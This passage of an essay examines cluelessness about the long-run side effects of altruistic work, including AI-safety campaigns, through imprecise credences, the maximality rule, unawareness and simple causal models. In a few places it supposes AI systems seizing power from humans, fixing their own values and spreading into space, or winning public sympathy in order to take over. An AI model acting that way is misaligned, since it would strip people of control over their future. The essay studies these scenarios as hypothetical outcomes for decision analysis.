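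His distinction provides a practical test for the side effects of AI-safety work, which is to ask whether an effect would still have followed if the speaker, the month or the head of government had been different. The campaign's effect on which children are born next year fails this test, but its tendency to encourage a race probably passes. Friederich acknowledges that the test isn't perfect. In one of his examples, Alice reaches a fork in the road on her way to catch a boat and has no idea which branch leads to the harbour. Her choice reliably determines whether she catches the boat, yet her cluelessness is simple because she has no reason to prefer either road.

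### Why long-term efforts may backfire

Greaves suggested in a 2020 talk that people worried about complex cluelessness could choose projects aimed at the long-term future from the start, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. Friederich thinks this doesn't avoid the problem and can make it worse.

A person can affect the world a hundred years from now only by changing something today and relying on a chain of causes to carry the effect forward. If small disturbances can easily redirect the chain, the result depends on luck. A reliable intervention therefore needs a chain that is fairly insensitive to them, which in practice means one that runs through things like governments, companies and markets. But these also respond to the intervention in other ways, and some of those responses are just as lasting and just as predictable in kind. So an intervention that can reliably shape the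 future is likely to have systematic side effects as well.

His most detailed example is research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The research is meant to show policymakers whether the technique is feasible, so that they can plan for it and use it to lower temperatures. But policymakers who come to see it as an option may try less hard to cut emissions, and warming could end up worse. The particles would also change rainfall. Even a small trial could weaken the resolve to cut emissions, so it is hard to test the idea without causing some of the feared harm.

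Friederich contrasts this with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. The charity evaluator GiveWell examined whether the foundation's work might do harm by breeding resistant mosquitoes, distorting local markets for nets, treating people in the same community unequally or drawing skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these harms was likely to outweigh the benefits. GiveWell could investigate them because the foundation had a record to study and the effects would show up where the foundation worked.

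One of his AI examples is staying at the front of AI development to outcompete less careful rivals. This could produce very capable AI before people agree on how to keep it from acting against human interests. Similarly, cutting a country's nuclear stockpile could make war more likely by reducing its ability to retaliate, which would make a first strike against it more tempting.

These examples show how well-meant efforts could backfire, but not how often they do. Friederich doesn't count past attempts, so his claim that such efforts are "prone to backfiring" rests on the general point that the causes are complicated. Complicated causes can also produce unplanned benefits. His argument therefore supports complex cluelessness about long-term projects better than it supports pessimism. He accepts that such projects may be worth doing if the stakes are high enough.

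### Imprecise credences and the maximality rule

If the odds are unclear, one can try to represent them as unclear. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a stranger who pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste. Any precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 18, 54 or 91 percent, seems arbitrary. More evidence about the bag would help, but more careful arithmetic would not.

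Many philosophers think the right response to such evidence is an imprecise credence, which is a degree of belief represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Each function assigns a probability to every relevant claim. The set is like a committee in which every member has definite opinions and the evidence gives no reason to expel any of them. Some members might put the chance of toothpaste at 10 percent and others at 80 percent.

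A person with such a set can't choose the option with the highest expected value, because that option may differ between functions. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) considers the maximality rule, under which the person prefers A to B if and only if A has the higher expected value on every function in the set. An option is permissible as long as no alternative beats it on every function. If the functions disagree about two options, she prefers neither, but she doesn't regard them as equally good.

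The forum essay *A note against the maximality rule* describes someone whose probability that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. If we assign a pause an invented value of +100 if it reduces the risk and −100 if it increases it, its expected value ranges from −10 to +30. Under the maximality rule, she therefore has no preference between pausing and not pausing.

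The same happens with the invented publicity campaign, whose expected value was 110 − 200*p*, where *p* is the probability that its side effect is bad. If *p* could reasonably be anything from 20 to 80 percent, the campaign's expected value compared with doing nothing ranges from +70 to −50.

### Why "unclear" differs from "zero"

Adding a small bonus to one of two options shows whether they are exactly equal. A free biscuit with one of two identical cups of coffee would settle the choice between them, but it would not settle a choice between two careers. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes the attitude in the career case as insensitive to "mild sweetening". Someone with this attitude has no preference between A and B, and prefers a slightly improved A to the original, yet still has no preference between the improved A and B.

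Suppose a donor offers to add a certain benefit of +1 if the campaign goes ahead.

| Value of the campaign compared with doing nothing | With a sure +1 added | Result under the maximality rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 (a true tie) | +1 | Prefer the campaign |
| −50 to +70 (unclear) | −49 to +71 | Still no preference |

When the side effect is unclear, the campaign would need a bonus of more than 50 to be preferable to doing nothing. Treating the unclear effect as zero therefore changes what one should choose. If the side effect counts as zero, the campaign is worth +10 and beats a rival project worth +8 for certain. If the campaign's value instead ranges from −50 to +70, the difference between the two projects ranges from −58 to +62, and neither is preferable.

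Greaves makes a related point about how such choices feel. In an old philosophical story, Buridan's ass starves because it can't choose between two equally good options. Most people would pick one without unease, because they know they lose nothing either way. Someone who is clueless about a campaign doesn't know that, so they may feel uneasy whichever option they choose.

Under the maximality rule, both running the campaign and dropping it are permissible. But the person can no longer claim that impartial concern for everyone's welfare favours running it.

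### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for less than that. Saving a life is better than granting a wish, so it seems obvious that an impartial donor should give to the Against Malaria Foundation.

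Mogensen argues that this comparison covers only a tiny part of what is at stake. Saving children's lives may make the population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children, and studies disagree about which. A larger population may produce more inventions but also do more damage to the environment. These effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing this risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, a change of one in 10¹⁶ in the probability of extinction matters at least as much as saving one life. Nobody has evidence that could rule out bednets changing the probability by that much in either direction.

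He concludes that a reasonable person's set of probability functions will include at least one on which Make-A-Wish does more good than the malaria charity. Under the maximality rule, an impartial donor therefore need not prefer either charity to the other.

Mogensen doubts that projects aimed directly at preventing extinction escape this argument, even though their intended effect is as large as their side effects. He mentions spreading awareness of the dangers of AI as one such project, and says we have no good evidence that such efforts achieve their ultimate aims. Their results would unfold over periods too long for anyone to observe. He leaves the detailed comparison to further study but expects that such projects won't turn out to be obligatory.

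The weakest step is the claim about which functions belong in the set. Mogensen admits that he can't prove the set must be so wide, and that his argument rests largely on intuition. There is no accepted method for deriving the set from the evidence. He is also inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual recommendations are correct, but he can't find a theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty.

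### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences. He imagines someone who is offered two bets in quick succession on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. She knows that both offers are coming, her opinion of H won't change between them, and she cares only about money.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
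| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

Accepting both bets guarantees $5, so it seems irrational to refuse both. A person with one definite probability never refuses both, because Bet A is worth taking if her probability of H is below 60 percent and Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40 percent. But suppose her probability ranges from 10 to 80 percent. The expected value of Bet A then ranges from +$12.50 to −$5, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to +$10. The maximality rule lets her refuse each bet when it is offered, and so turn down a certain $5.

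The same could happen to a funder of AI-safety work. One project might do well only if countries start to race, and another only if they don't. If the funder considers each grant separately, they could reject both because the value of each is unclear, even though funding the pair was certain to do some good.

One could avoid this by acting on the middle of the range. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range. Someone whose probability for H runs from 10 to 80 percent would have to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. If the evidence is too thin to justify a probability of exactly 45 percent, it seems too thin to justify a price of exactly $45.

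Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga has not made his case. A reply could apply the maximality rule to whole plans. Accepting both bets is worth $5 on every function in the set and refusing both is worth nothing, so the rule forbids planning to refuse both. The difficulty arises only if the person judges each bet in isolation. Elga could still ask why someone who has refused Bet A should feel bound to accept Bet B, when Bet B considered alone is optional.

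The philosopher Isaac Levi, whom Elga discusses, accepted that refusing both bets can be rational. Elga finds this implausible but says he has no further argument against it. Elga's case is therefore a serious objection to the maximality rule, but it does not prove that everyone must have exact probabilities.

### Fragile guesses

Gregory Lewis, who has written about cluelessness for the effective altruism movement, also defends single best guesses. He agrees with Greaves that there is a deeper problem than ordinary risk, but thinks a range of probabilities describes it badly. He thinks the important distinction is between resilient and fragile credences. A credence is resilient if further thought or evidence is unlikely to change it much, and fragile if it could easily change. If someone gives a probability of 50 percent both to heads on a coin she has tossed a thousand times and to a political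 claim she first heard a minute ago, only her credence in the political claim is fragile.

Lewis thinks this explains the difference between simple and complex cluelessness. No amount of study will show which way to move your hand to prevent hurricanes, so it makes sense to stop thinking about it. It is very hard to tell whether economic growth is good for the long-term future, but study could improve the answer. When a decision depends heavily on a fragile guess, it is often best to investigate before acting.

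The campaign shows when it is worthwhile to do a study first. Suppose the best guess is that the side effect is 50 percent likely to be bad, which makes the campaign worth +10, and that a study would move this figure to either 40 or 60 percent with equal probability. The campaign would be worth +30 at 40 percent and should go ahead, but it would be worth −10 at 60 percent and should stop. Doing the study first therefore raises the expected value from +10 to +15. If the study could move the figure only to 49 or 51 percent, the campaign would go ahead either way, so the study would be worth nothing.

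Lewis also objects that the maximality rule lets a single function block a preference, even if nearly all the others support it. Worse, some sets never narrow. If someone starts with every possible opinion about a coin's bias, then after any number of heads the set will still contain functions that make tails more likely on the next toss. People usually have a rough sense that some probabilities are more reasonable than others, and he thinks they should use it to form one estimate. He adds that forecasters' quick guesses about world events tend to beat chance, a claim that needs separate examination.

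A defender of imprecise credences can accept much of this, and can drop the least plausible probability functions if there are grounds for trusting some more than others. But a rough sense that 30 percent is more reasonable than 80 percent doesn't single out 47 percent, and in the campaign a difference of a few points can reverse the decision. The fragility of the guess is a good reason to study further, but it doesn't settle what to do if the figure is still fragile afterwards, or if there is no time for a study. Deciding whether the study is worthwhile also requires probabilities for its possible results, and the evidence for those may be just as thin.

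### Deferring to a better-informed self

The last argument for a single best guess concerns what people should prefer when they know what they would prefer with more information. We can adapt Hare's puzzle about sweetening to the campaign. One sealed envelope contains an order to run the campaign and another contains an order to drop it. A fair coin decided which order went where. Somebody then attaches a sure benefit of +1 to the left envelope, and you have to choose an envelope without opening either.

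The left envelope seems better, because each envelope has the same chance of containing each order and the left one adds a bonus. But suppose the campaign's value runs from −50 to +70. If you could see inside the envelopes, you would have no preference whichever one held the campaign, because the bonus is too small to create one. If you should defer to what you would think with more information, you should have no preference now. Someone with a single best guess avoids this conflict. If she values the campaign at +10, the left envelope is better by 11 if it contains the campaign and worse by 9 if it does not, which averages to +1, the value of the bonus.

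Hare takes the sweetened option and rejects that kind of deference. You can do the same with imprecise credences. Before you open the envelopes, the left one is better by exactly 1 on every function in the set, because the coin makes everything else equal. Opening them removes that equality. The drawback is that you know in advance that looking will replace your clear preference with none, which is an odd effect for information to have.

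In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) make a more general argument using a weaker principle of the same kind, which they call Negative Dominance. Under this principle, one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that a slightly improved artist's life is still incomparable with the banker's. Suppose also that a coin toss decides how two people will live.

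| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | One artist, one banker | The same, with the roles swapped |
| Gamble 2 | Two slightly better-off artists | Two bankers |

Every outcome of Gamble 1 is incomparable with every outcome of Gamble 2, so under Negative Dominance neither gamble is better. But each person has an even chance of either career in both gambles, and the artist's life is slightly better in Gamble 2. Gamble 2 is therefore better for both people, and so seems better overall. Tarsney and colleagues argue from this contradiction that the two lives are comparable, and that any two outcomes can be ranked.

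They also describe rejecting Negative Dominance as a way out. They think this is especially natural for people who see incomparability as disagreement between several complete rankings, none of which is determinately correct. A set of probability functions under the maximality rule has much the same structure, since each function ranks all the options and one option is preferred to another only if every function ranks it higher.

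More importantly, the argument is about the value of outcomes, while the campaign is hard to assess mainly because the probabilities are unclear. A world in which it recruits many able researchers (+110) is plainly better than one in which it starts a race (−90). Even if we can rank every pair of outcomes, we may still not know how likely each one is.

### What a best guess implies for side effects

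If the arguments for a single best guess succeed, rational people have exact probabilities, so there is always an expected value to act on. The forum post *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, which shares its title with Elga's paper, uses his argument to reject the claim that impartial altruists are never justified in preferring one action to another.

But that value is an estimate, and the estimate for side effects doesn't have to be zero. Lewis, who favours best guesses, says that someone who has no idea what to think about an action's later effects should not assume that they add up to nothing. Elga holds that a rational person must have exact probabilities, but he says his argument doesn't select particular ones, and he allows that several different assignments may be reasonable on the same evidence. One careful person may think the campaign's side effect is 45 percent likely to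 be bad and value the campaign at +20. Another may say 60 percent, value it at −10 and oppose it. Someone who says 50 percent, and therefore counts the side effect as zero, has to argue for that figure too.

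## Considerations nobody has thought of yet

People can argue about how likely each of the side effects discussed so far is, such as a campaign starting a race or bringing in researchers. But a campaign will probably also have effects that nobody has thought of. The argument from symmetry may seem stronger for these, because we have no specific reasons on either side, so Greaves's point that the two sides rest on different reasons doesn't obviously apply.

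### Unawareness and the catch-all

Unawareness means not having thought of a possibility at all, or having thought of it only vaguely. It differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as not knowing how a die will land, where we can list the possible results. A doctor in 1970 who listed the diseases that might kill young adults in 1990 could not have included AIDS, however carefully he assigned probabilities to the others.

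Logicians and economists have built formal models of unawareness. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, uses partial descriptions of the world, some of which add detail to others. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applies the idea to people who want to do good for everyone. In his terms, a person's awareness set contains the possibilities she has thought of. His example has three, in which the world is taken over by a superintelligent AI with aims of its own, one aligned with fairly benevolent people, or one aligned with fairly malevolent people. All other possible worlds go into a single category called the catch-all.

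To compare a campaign with doing nothing, one would have to add two terms:

difference in expected value = difference from the listed possibilities + difference from the catch-all.

The argument from symmetry sets the second term to zero, on the ground that the catch-all adds the same amount to both options.

The listed possibilities are vague too. An AI that takes over might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans one percent of the reachable universe. DiGiovanni imagines one reasonable person who gives these versions weights of 80 and 20 percent, and another who gives them 20 and 80. With made-up values of 0 and 10 for the two versions, the same listed future is worth 2 to the first person and 8 to the second. DiGiovanni thinks nothing settles which weights are right, so he keeps every reasonable weighting and compares options by the maximality rule.

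Dividing the future into categories that cover everything would not remove the catch-all. DiGiovanni argues that each category would still contain a huge range of worlds, most of which nobody has imagined, so each would need a catch-all of its own. The number of categories also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI development is fast or whether the public sympathises with AI systems, give 1,024 categories, and twenty give more than a million.

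### DiGiovanni's three premises

In June 2026 DiGiovanni restated his argument in *Cluelessness* as three premises.

1. *Normative.* To be justified in preferring A to B out of impartial concern for everyone, we need to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. *Conceptual.* If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting this idealised self to rank A above B, below it or exactly level with it. The two are then incomparable.
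3. *Empirical.* Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

He concludes that impartial concern for everyone never justifies preferring one action to another. He still thinks that honesty, compassion and other values can guide a choice.

The normative premise rules out relying on a rule of thumb for its own sake. Suppose a funder follows the rule that it is good to support careful people working on important problems. DiGiovanni would ask why we should expect following this rule to lead to better total consequences, including those nobody has thought of. This seems a fair question for someone who acts for the sake of total consequences, but it has less force against someone who funds careful people for another reason.

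Greaves and MacAskill dispute the conceptual premise. In DiGiovanni's summary, they reply that people also lack information under ordinary uncertainty and can still weigh possible outcomes against each other. He answers that an uncertain person can at least say which outcomes she is weighing. The gambler with the die knows what a six would win her, but someone facing the catch-all doesn't know what she is putting a value on. This makes any particular number hard to defend, though people who accept Elga's argument will say that a rational person needs one anyway.

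The empirical premise is the boldest of the three because it covers every pair of actions. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021 that, on every probability function in any reasonable set, work to reduce AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly understates how such work could backfire, and supports his view with a numerical model of one AI-safety project.

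Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that people are unaware of some consequences of everything they do, and nobody thinks this makes ordinary decisions impossible. DiGiovanni accepts that ordinary decisions differ only in degree from attempts to improve the whole future. He proposes that two options become incomparable when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. If the only aim is to relieve a headache, no sensible way of filling in the details makes taking an aspirin a mistake. He thinks the comparison does depend on arbitrary choices when the aim is to improve the whole future, because we understand the relevant causes far less well.

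But if everything in the catch-all cancelled out, the empirical premise would lose much of its support, so DiGiovanni needs an argument against setting the catch-all to zero.

### How one discovery changes the estimate of the rest

Suppose somebody campaigns for the welfare of AI systems that may be conscious, and has set the catch-all to zero. She then learns of a possible harm she hadn't thought of. If people sympathise with AI systems, a dangerous one may more easily win their support and take over. She now has to count this harm, and DiGiovanni argues that she also has to ask what its discovery implies about the considerations she still hasn't found. If the first surprise was bad, the others may be too, in which case the catch-all is no longer zero.

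In an invented example, a campaign has a direct effect of +2 and ten unknown side effects, each worth either +1 or −1. Three people value the campaign at +2 because they think the side effects sum to zero in expectation, but they think so for different reasons. Alice thinks every number of bad side effects from 0 to 10 is equally likely. Bea thinks a separate toss of a fair coin settled each one. Carol knows that exactly five are bad. Then one of the ten, picked at random, turns out to be bad.

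| | Expected sum of the other nine | Expected sum of all ten | Value of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (number of bad ones unknown) | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| Bea (ten separate coin tosses) | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Carol (exactly five are bad) | +1 | 0 | +2 |

If all ten side effects are bad, a random pick is certain to be bad, and if only one is, the chance is one in ten. A bad pick therefore makes it more likely that many are bad, and Alice's average estimate of the number of bad ones rises from five to seven. Setting aside the one picked, she expects six bad and three good among the remaining nine, for a sum of −3. Carol's total stays at five bad ones, so removing the one picked leaves four bad and five good.

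All three reason correctly from their starting points, but one discovery makes Alice oppose a campaign that the other two still support. The catch-all stays at zero only for Bea, because she is sure that no side effect carries information about the others. Real side effects usually do carry such information. For example, if we discover that one government reacted badly to a warning, other governments are more likely to react badly too.

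Someone who resets the catch-all to zero after every discovery must therefore hold something like Bea's view, which is a substantial belief about how side effects are related. Ignorance doesn't justify that belief, since Alice knows the least of the three and her estimate changes the most.

### Which considerations people happen to notice

The calculation assumed that every side effect was equally likely to be discovered first, but people don't discover considerations at random. DiGiovanni lists several possible biases. People who like to act may think more readily of reasons acting would help, and cautious people of what could go wrong. What people notice also depends on their interests, what they happen to read and whom they talk to. In a small community, many people may repeat the founders' ideas without looking far beyond them.

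The direction of the update can depend on these habits. In the next table, Alice again starts out treating every number of bad side effects as equally likely, and the first side effect discovered is again bad. Only the way people notice side effects changes.

| How the first side effect comes to light | Expected sum of the other nine |
|---|---|
| Good ones are three times as easy to notice | −4.4 |
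| All are equally easy to notice | −3 |
| Bad ones are three times as easy to notice | −1.8 |
| Critics look only for bad ones, and find one if there is any | 0 |
| The rarer kind stands out and gets noticed first | +2.8 |

Suppose AI-safety work has ten side effects, and the first one discovered is bad. If good side effects are easier to notice, finding a bad one suggests that there are many more. If critics were looking only for harm, the discovery shows only that at least one of the ten is bad. That raises the expected number of bad side effects from 5 to 5.5, so the other nine would include, on average, 4.5 good and 4.5 bad. If people tend to notice whatever is unusual, finding a bad one suggests that most of the others are good.

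Alice may have no idea which of these descriptions fits her. Not knowing the direction of the bias doesn't justify treating it as zero, because she doesn't know that there is no bias or that the possible biases balance. Suppose she narrows it down to two rows, "all are equally easy to notice" and "the rarer kind gets noticed first". The nine sum to zero only if she gives the second a probability of about 52 percent. At 40 percent the sum is about −0.7, and at 60 percent it is about +0.5. Not knowing which row fits her gives her no reason to choose 52 percent.

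DiGiovanni discussed a sharper version of the case for symmetry in a July 2026 question session, *AMA*. A questioner borrowed an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which an urn contains coins with a grey side and a black side. The coins have all sorts of biases, but for every coin that favours grey, another favours black by the same amount. If someone draws a coin and tosses it, the probability of grey should be exactly one half, even though we know very little about that coin. The questioner asked why the catch-all should be any different, since any reason to think it favoured one side would be something we had already thought of and could weigh like any other reason.

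DiGiovanni agrees about the urn but replies that we can have reasons to think a set of possibilities is lopsided without being able to name any of its members. This seems correct. We can be sure the urn is balanced because we know how it was filled. If we learned instead that someone who preferred grey had picked the coins, we could no longer justify a probability of exactly one half, even though we hadn't seen any of them. We know of several such influences on which considerations people find, and they aren't each offset by an equal and opposite influence.

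The questioner then asked whether the catch-all could be unbalanced only by as much as these biases could plausibly matter. This limit is useful because, if the possible biases are mild and the undiscovered effects small, the catch-all may be too small to change a decision even though it isn't zero.

DiGiovanni thinks we have positive grounds for believing that the catch-all, meaning the considerations we haven't thought of or have thought of only vaguely, includes weighty reasons both for and against an action, and that our information about their balance is ambiguous. He clarified in September 2026 that he relies on these grounds and not on the mere possibility of an unknown reason against the action. Several critics had taken him to be arguing that because such a reason might always exist, nobody can ever be justified in acting. That argument would be weak, since an unknown reason for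 the action might exist as well. He added that ignoring the catch-all altogether would not solve the problem, because the possibilities we have thought of are still too vague to weigh.

### "Then update"

In a comment on DiGiovanni's restatement, Robi Rahman replied that if a discovery is evidence about what we are still missing, we have information about the direction of our error. He said we should then correct the estimate, act on the new one and stop calling ourselves clueless.

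This is good advice for Alice in the first table. She knows how the side effect came to light, so she can calculate that the other nine sum to −3 and drop the campaign. DiGiovanni replied to Rahman that our real position is different, because our information points in several directions and the overall update is ambiguous. He insists that an ambiguous update is not the same as no update. In the second table, Rahman is asking Alice to correct her estimate when she doesn't know which row to use.

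Rahman could say that she should then assign a probability to each row and average them. She can do that, but other reasonable people would choose other probabilities, and some would get an average with the opposite sign. Unawareness doesn't resolve whether she should act on her own average anyway, which is the same dispute as the earlier one about single best guesses.

Rahman's reply doesn't support cancellation either. If he is right, the evidence moves the catch-all to some new value, and anyone who still treats it as zero is ignoring that evidence. He and DiGiovanni disagree about whether we can work out the correction, but neither gives a reason to think it is zero.

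### Predicting one's own revisions

Ben West offers a more technical defence of ordinary expected values in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026). West argues that unawareness often comes from a lack of time to think. A person may know that people who give up beef often eat more chicken, and that it takes many more chickens than cows to supply the same amount of food. She may still never have put these facts together and concluded that a campaign against beef could increase the number of animals on factory farms. When somebody points this out, she gets the result of a calculation she could have done herself.

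West assumes that rational people can't predict which way further thought will move their estimates. People who expect further thought to lower their estimate of a campaign's value should lower it now. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale. West adds that a bookmaker who knew how someone's estimates would drift could take money from that person by betting on the drift.

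This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a record of unpleasant surprises is a reason to rate an intervention below its current estimate. If the record is a reason for pessimism, the current estimate should already include it. But West's condition doesn't determine what the current estimate should be. Alice, Bea and Carol all satisfy it. Before the first discovery, Alice thinks her estimate for the ten side effects is equally likely to move to −4 or +4, so on average she expects no change. Bea expects hers to move to −1 or +1 with equal probability, and Carol expects hers to stay at zero whatever happens. The bookmaker can't exploit any of them, because none of their estimates drifts predictably.

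After the bad discovery, their estimates are −4, −1 and 0. Under West's condition, each of them should then expect no further change on average, so Alice should expect to stay near −4. The condition implies an estimate of zero only for someone who already had that estimate for some other reason. People have by now made many discoveries about the side effects of AI-safety work, so we have no reason to presume that anyone's estimate should still be what it was before the first one.

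The condition also doesn't show that everyone must have a single estimate. West assumes that there is one correct verdict for an idealised reasoner to reach, and that a person has one current estimate of it. But someone with an imprecise credence can meet the condition with each probability function in her set. If she can't decide between the views of Alice, Bea and Carol, she can keep all three, revise each correctly and end up with a range from −4 to 0. West's argument shows that having a single estimate is coherent, which DiGiovanni doesn't need to deny.

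### Are the undiscovered effects small?

West also has an argument about magnitude, and it is more promising. Write *v* for the current estimate of how much better A is than B, and *R* for the total squared movement that one expects in this estimate under unlimited further thought. The probability that further thought would reverse the ranking is then at most

1 / (1 + *v*²/*R*).

This follows from Cantelli's inequality, a standard result that holds whatever the shape of the probability distribution. To keep the chance of a reversal below 5 percent, *v* must be at least about 4.4 times the square root of *R*. An advantage of 10 therefore has a less than 5 percent chance of being reversed if one expects further thought to move the estimate by no more than about 2.3.

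The formula is less helpful when side effects may be large. The invented publicity campaign has a direct effect of +10. Suppose that enough thought would reveal whether its side effect is +100 or −100. The estimate would move by 100 in one direction or the other, so *R* is 10,000, and the formula gives an upper bound of 99 percent on the chance of a reversal, although the real chance is 50 percent.

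The answer therefore depends on whether *R* is small. West thinks it usually shrinks quickly, because people tend to think of the most important considerations first. Someone choosing between two AI-safety projects will start with how soon each would finish and how useful the results would be, and only much later consider which one a friend finds cooler. As her revisions get smaller, she can estimate how much her estimate will still change and decide when to stop.

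He compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which searches for longer when its preferred move keeps changing. In one of his examples, the program switched moves on its sixteenth round of search, switched back on the eighteenth, and stopped on the twentieth, after its choice had stayed the same for three rounds.

In a comment on the essay, Pedro Afonso objected that chess programs can rely on such rules because developers tuned them on a very large number of games, and the future may not resemble anything people have practised on. West replied that the inequality holds in any case, but accepted that the estimate of *R* depends on past experience. He also grants that Bob might become a powerful politician, in which case the question about Bob was the most important of all. West claims that people first consider whatever matters most *according to their own picture of the world*, which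 limits how often thinking will surprise them. That picture can still be very wrong, and he says that someone's best guess about the long-run future may be quite bad.

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays and that West's made the shortlist. The three judges withheld the largest prize, worth up to $50,000, because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the judges and another, Mogensen, had published a similar argument.

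One way to estimate *R* is to look at how often people's views have reversed before. Nick Bostrom introduced the term "crucial consideration" in 2007, and the forum's entry *Crucial consideration* uses it for a consideration that calls for a major reassessment of a cause or intervention. DiGiovanni thinks altruists have found so many crucial considerations that they should expect to be missing more.

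West disputed this record in the July question session. One supposed surprise is that warning people about a danger can make it worse by drawing attention to it. Bostrom had named this "attention hazard" by 2011, and West recalls someone telling him at a conference in 2015 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing net harm for this reason. He thinks he first read about the beef problem in a post from 2007. In his view, people knew about these risks but misjudged their size. He also thinks that effective altruists now mostly discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016, as one would expect if they had found the largest considerations early.

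DiGiovanni replied that many of these people were only vaguely aware of the risks, and gave them too little weight because they couldn't picture the specific events that would lead to harm. The distinction is hard to apply to real cases, since almost any surprise looks in hindsight like a detailed version of some vague worry. But it affects how much West's observation should reassure us. If vague worries often become decisive once somebody fills in the details, the estimates may not have settled even though the list of worries has hardly grown since 2016.

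Another participant in the session thought ten or twenty years was too short to judge by, and suggested gunpowder as an example. Chinese alchemists discovered it while looking for a way to live forever, and they could hardly have foreseen that it would lead to modern artillery.

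## Simple models of size and sign

Many of the events between an alchemist's workshop and modern artillery could have gone differently. One might therefore give little weight to effects at the end of such long chains and judge an action by its most immediate effects. If that is right, side effects can be ignored because they are small, whether they are good or bad. Explicit models are a good way to check arguments like this because they make the assumptions visible, but people mostly have to make up the numbers.

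### Do remote effects fade?

In *Beware brittle arguments*, Christiano (2013) considers trends that seem good but that a clever argument can make look bad. Economic growth often improves people's lives, for example, but it could also increase meat consumption or accidents. Christiano thinks such arguments are usually too weak to overturn the presumption that the trend is good, because each relies on several uncertain claims and focuses on one drawback. If an argument has five steps, and each is 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole argument has about a 17 percent chance of being right.

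DiGiovanni reconstructs a more general argument along these lines. An action's expected effect is the sum of its possible effects, each weighted by how likely it is. The more steps it takes to argue for an effect, the less we should believe in it, since each step could be mistaken. If belief falls fast enough with each added step, the effects we can reach in one step make up nearly all of the total, and a modest amount of research will find most of them.

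A simple model shows how fast the expected size of effects grows or shrinks with each step. Suppose each effect has *k* possible further effects, each of which happens with probability *p* and is *s* times as large as the effect that caused it. If the direct effect has size 1 and we ignore for now whether effects are good or bad, the expected total size of the effects at step *n* is (*kps*)ⁿ.

With invented figures of *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, *kps* is 0.5 for five possible further effects and 1.2 for twelve.

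| Step | Total size if *kps* = 0.5 | Total size if *kps* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 6.2 |
| Steps 1 to 10 together | 1.0 | 31.2 |

Any five-step chain has the same 3 percent chance in both columns. But there are 3,125 possible chains of that length when each effect has five branches, and almost 249,000 when each has twelve. So we can't tell whether long chains matter in total just from the fact that each one is unlikely.

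If *kps* = 0.5, the later effects shrink quickly but still add up to 1, the same size as the direct effect. If they were all harmful, the action would achieve nothing. The direct effect outweighs all the later effects combined only if *kps* is below 0.5.

The net effect also depends on whether the later effects have the same sign. If a separate coin toss decided whether each one was good or bad, most of them would offset each other, and the typical net effect at step *n* would be (*s*√(*kp*))ⁿ. With twelve branches this is about 0.49ⁿ, so the net effect fades even though the total size grows. However, a slight imbalance between good and bad is enough to change this result. The first ten steps have a total size of 31.2, so if 51.6 percent of that is bad and 48.4 percent is good, the expected net harm cancels the direct effect. Effects with a common cause could easily be that unbalanced.

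DiGiovanni accepts that an effect with a simple argument behind it holds in more possible worlds than one with a complicated argument, but he objects that this tells us little about the complicated effects taken together. To ignore them, we would need either a reason to think they average out to something small or a low limit on their total probability. He thinks we have neither, because there are so many effects we haven't thought of. In the model, this means nobody can count *k*. His objection shows that we can't infer a small total from long chains, but it isn't evidence that *kps* is above 1, and for many everyday actions *kps* may be far below 1.

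Christiano's second argument is about the direction of the side effects. Good developments often help each other, so any one of them probably has an overall effect close to the average for such developments. If this is true of AI-safety work, its side effects are good on average, and anyone who counts them as zero underestimates the work.

### Four possible futures

DiGiovanni has also built his own model, which estimates the value of one technical safety project. It assumes that the world will soon settle into one of four lasting conditions, and that the project matters only by changing how likely each is.

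- *Rogue*: AIs that have taken power from humans fix their own values in place and spread into space.
- *Benevolent*: relatively benevolent humans do the same with theirs.
- *Malevolent*: relatively malevolent humans do.
- *Other*: the catch-all for everything else.

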